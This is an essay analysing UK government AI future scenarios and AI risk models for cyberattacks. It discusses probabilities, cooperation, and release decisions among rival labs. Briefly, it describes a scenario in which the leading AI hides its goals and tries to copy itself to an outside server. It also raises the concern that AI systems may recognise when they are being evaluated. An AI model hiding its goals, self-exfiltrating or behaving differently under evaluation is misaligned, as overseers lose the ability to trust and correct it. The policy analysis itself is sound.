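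In Slow Burn, progress slows and AI causes little disruption. Progress also slows in Open Frontier, but freely downloadable models help businesses and criminals. In the next two scenarios, AI matches most people at most cognitive tasks. It mainly assists workers in Augmented Growth, where allied countries agree on safety standards, but replaces many of them in Transformation Economy, where two American companies dominate the market. In Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at almost everything, the United States and China are in an arms race, and the leading system hides its own goals.

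The levels of security and cooperation in these futures are assumptions. In the 2023 exercise, the team took two extremes for each of five uncertainties, which gave 32 combinations. It removed the implausible ones, leaving 13, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. For the 2026 edition, the team rewrote the scenarios, added a sixth uncertainty and introduced the Augmented Growth scenario to better balance risks and opportunities. The share of scenarios with very strong cooperation, one in five, is therefore not an estimate of the probability of such cooperation.

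An annex describes how the axes are expected to affect one another. Rapid gains in capability tend to reduce security and encourage an arms race, while cooperation makes common safety standards possible. Poor security could also push countries to cooperate, as in Augmented Growth, where dangerous incidents lead to better safety techniques and international standards. In Take-Off, a leaked memo suggests that the leading system tried to copy itself to an outside server, but people dismiss the concerns because of the race. Carlsmith and Soares disagreed about which of these responses to expect, and the scenarios don't explain why governments would respond one way rather than the other.

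The scenarios are also difficult to use for isolating the effect of cooperation. Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy have the same capability score and opposite scores for cooperation, but their other four scores differ too. Take-Off, the only scenario with a capability score above 3, has the lowest score for cooperation. An official therefore can't use the set to study how an international agreement would work once AI outperforms experts.

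### What officials can do without probabilities

The Government Office for Science says that its scenarios are not predictions, that the likelihood of each is "outside the scope" of its work, and that the real future will combine parts of several. Some passages still suggest what it considers likely. It expects global competition to continue, and it gives universal support for industry safety standards as an example of a surprising event.

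The scenarios also exclude UK government policy by design, so that officials can add a policy and test how it would perform in each future. Officials can instead work backwards from a future they want to the steps that would lead there, separating what the UK controls from what it can only influence. What falls into each category can change. When the health department adapted the scenarios, it redefined global cooperation partly as whether the UK builds or buys its AI, which is to some extent the government's own choice.

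Testing policies in five scenarios can identify one that works reasonably well in all of them, but it can't settle whether to adopt a policy that helps in one scenario and does harm in the others. Suppose a strict licensing law has a net benefit of 10 in Take-Off and a net harm of 2 in each of the other four. If exactly one of the five scenarios happens, the law is worthwhile only if Take-Off has more than about a 17% chance. A minister deciding on the law will use some estimate of that chance, whether stated or not.

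### Opponents who adapt and models that grow

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, the workshop paper by Jackson and colleagues, compares the two approaches to cyber risk. People from both projects helped write it. The paper points out that most risk models describe one likely attack against fixed defences. In practice, attackers and defenders respond to each other during an attack, and both change their methods from month to month.

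A modeller could add time steps, or rules for how defenders respond, but these additions need more estimates. The number of pairs of variables that might be correlated also grows quickly, from 10 with five variables to 45 with ten. Modellers could instead use agent-based modelling, a computer simulation in which attackers and defenders each follow their own rules. They could also keep a simple model and revise it after important changes, such as the release of a much stronger AI. Workshop participants worried that the field has too few resources to keep up.

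Jackson and colleagues suggest that many current models give a lower bound on risk, because they cover only some of the ways harm could happen. A lower bound can help a government decide which protections to fund first, but setting a safety limit requires an estimate of how bad things could get. The nine cyberattack models don't clearly give either, because together they leave out many kinds of attack, but the assumptions of full access and unchanging defences probably make the estimate for each scenario too high.

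The workshop paper discusses institutions mainly when it considers who should build and check the models. AI developers have strong commercial and geopolitical reasons to play down the risks of their systems. Some participants wanted developers to produce the basic risk models and independent evaluators to challenge those models. They also warned that an organisation should not audit a developer to which it provides services, and that people who disclose a danger before there is a remedy may need legal protection.

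These incentives can also affect the numbers. If a high benchmark score can stop a release, a lab has a reason to prefer tests that produce low scores. Using AI systems to simulate experts raises a related concern, because AI is then estimating the risks of AI. Jackson and colleagues warn that such estimates could become less reliable as the systems get better at recognising when someone is evaluating AI.

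### The user's choice and everyone else's

A lab deciding whether to release a model needs a forecast of its rivals' decisions, though not of its own. In the earlier example, unrestricted access to AI adds $29 million a year to the damage from cyberattacks. Suppose a rival has an equally capable model without safeguards, and has a 40% chance of releasing it if the lab doesn't release its model and a 90% chance if the lab releases first. Once one unprotected model is available, a second adds no further damage.

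If the lab's own model has no safeguards either, releasing it brings the added damage to $29 million. If the lab holds back, the expected added damage is still $11.6 million, because the rival may release its model anyway. The lab's release therefore adds about $17 million, less than a risk model without rivals would show. If the lab's safeguards are perfect, its release still adds an expected $14.5 million, because it makes the rival 50 percentage points more likely to follow. A risk model without rivals would show no added damage in that case.

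What a risk model needs to include also depends on who uses it. A regulator doesn't decide whether a lab releases its AI model, so it needs the probability of release and an estimate of how a new rule would change that probability. The nine cyberattack risk models provide neither, although Murray and colleagues hope regulators will use such models to set limits on risk.

It is fairly reasonable for British officials to treat rivalry between the United States and China as a background condition, because the UK has limited influence over it. A British law could still lead allies to adopt similar rules or companies to launch their products elsewhere. The Government Office for Science partly allows for this by telling officials to ask whether a proposal makes some scenarios more likely. American or Chinese officials would have to take that question much more seriously, because global cooperation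 depends heavily on their governments' choices.
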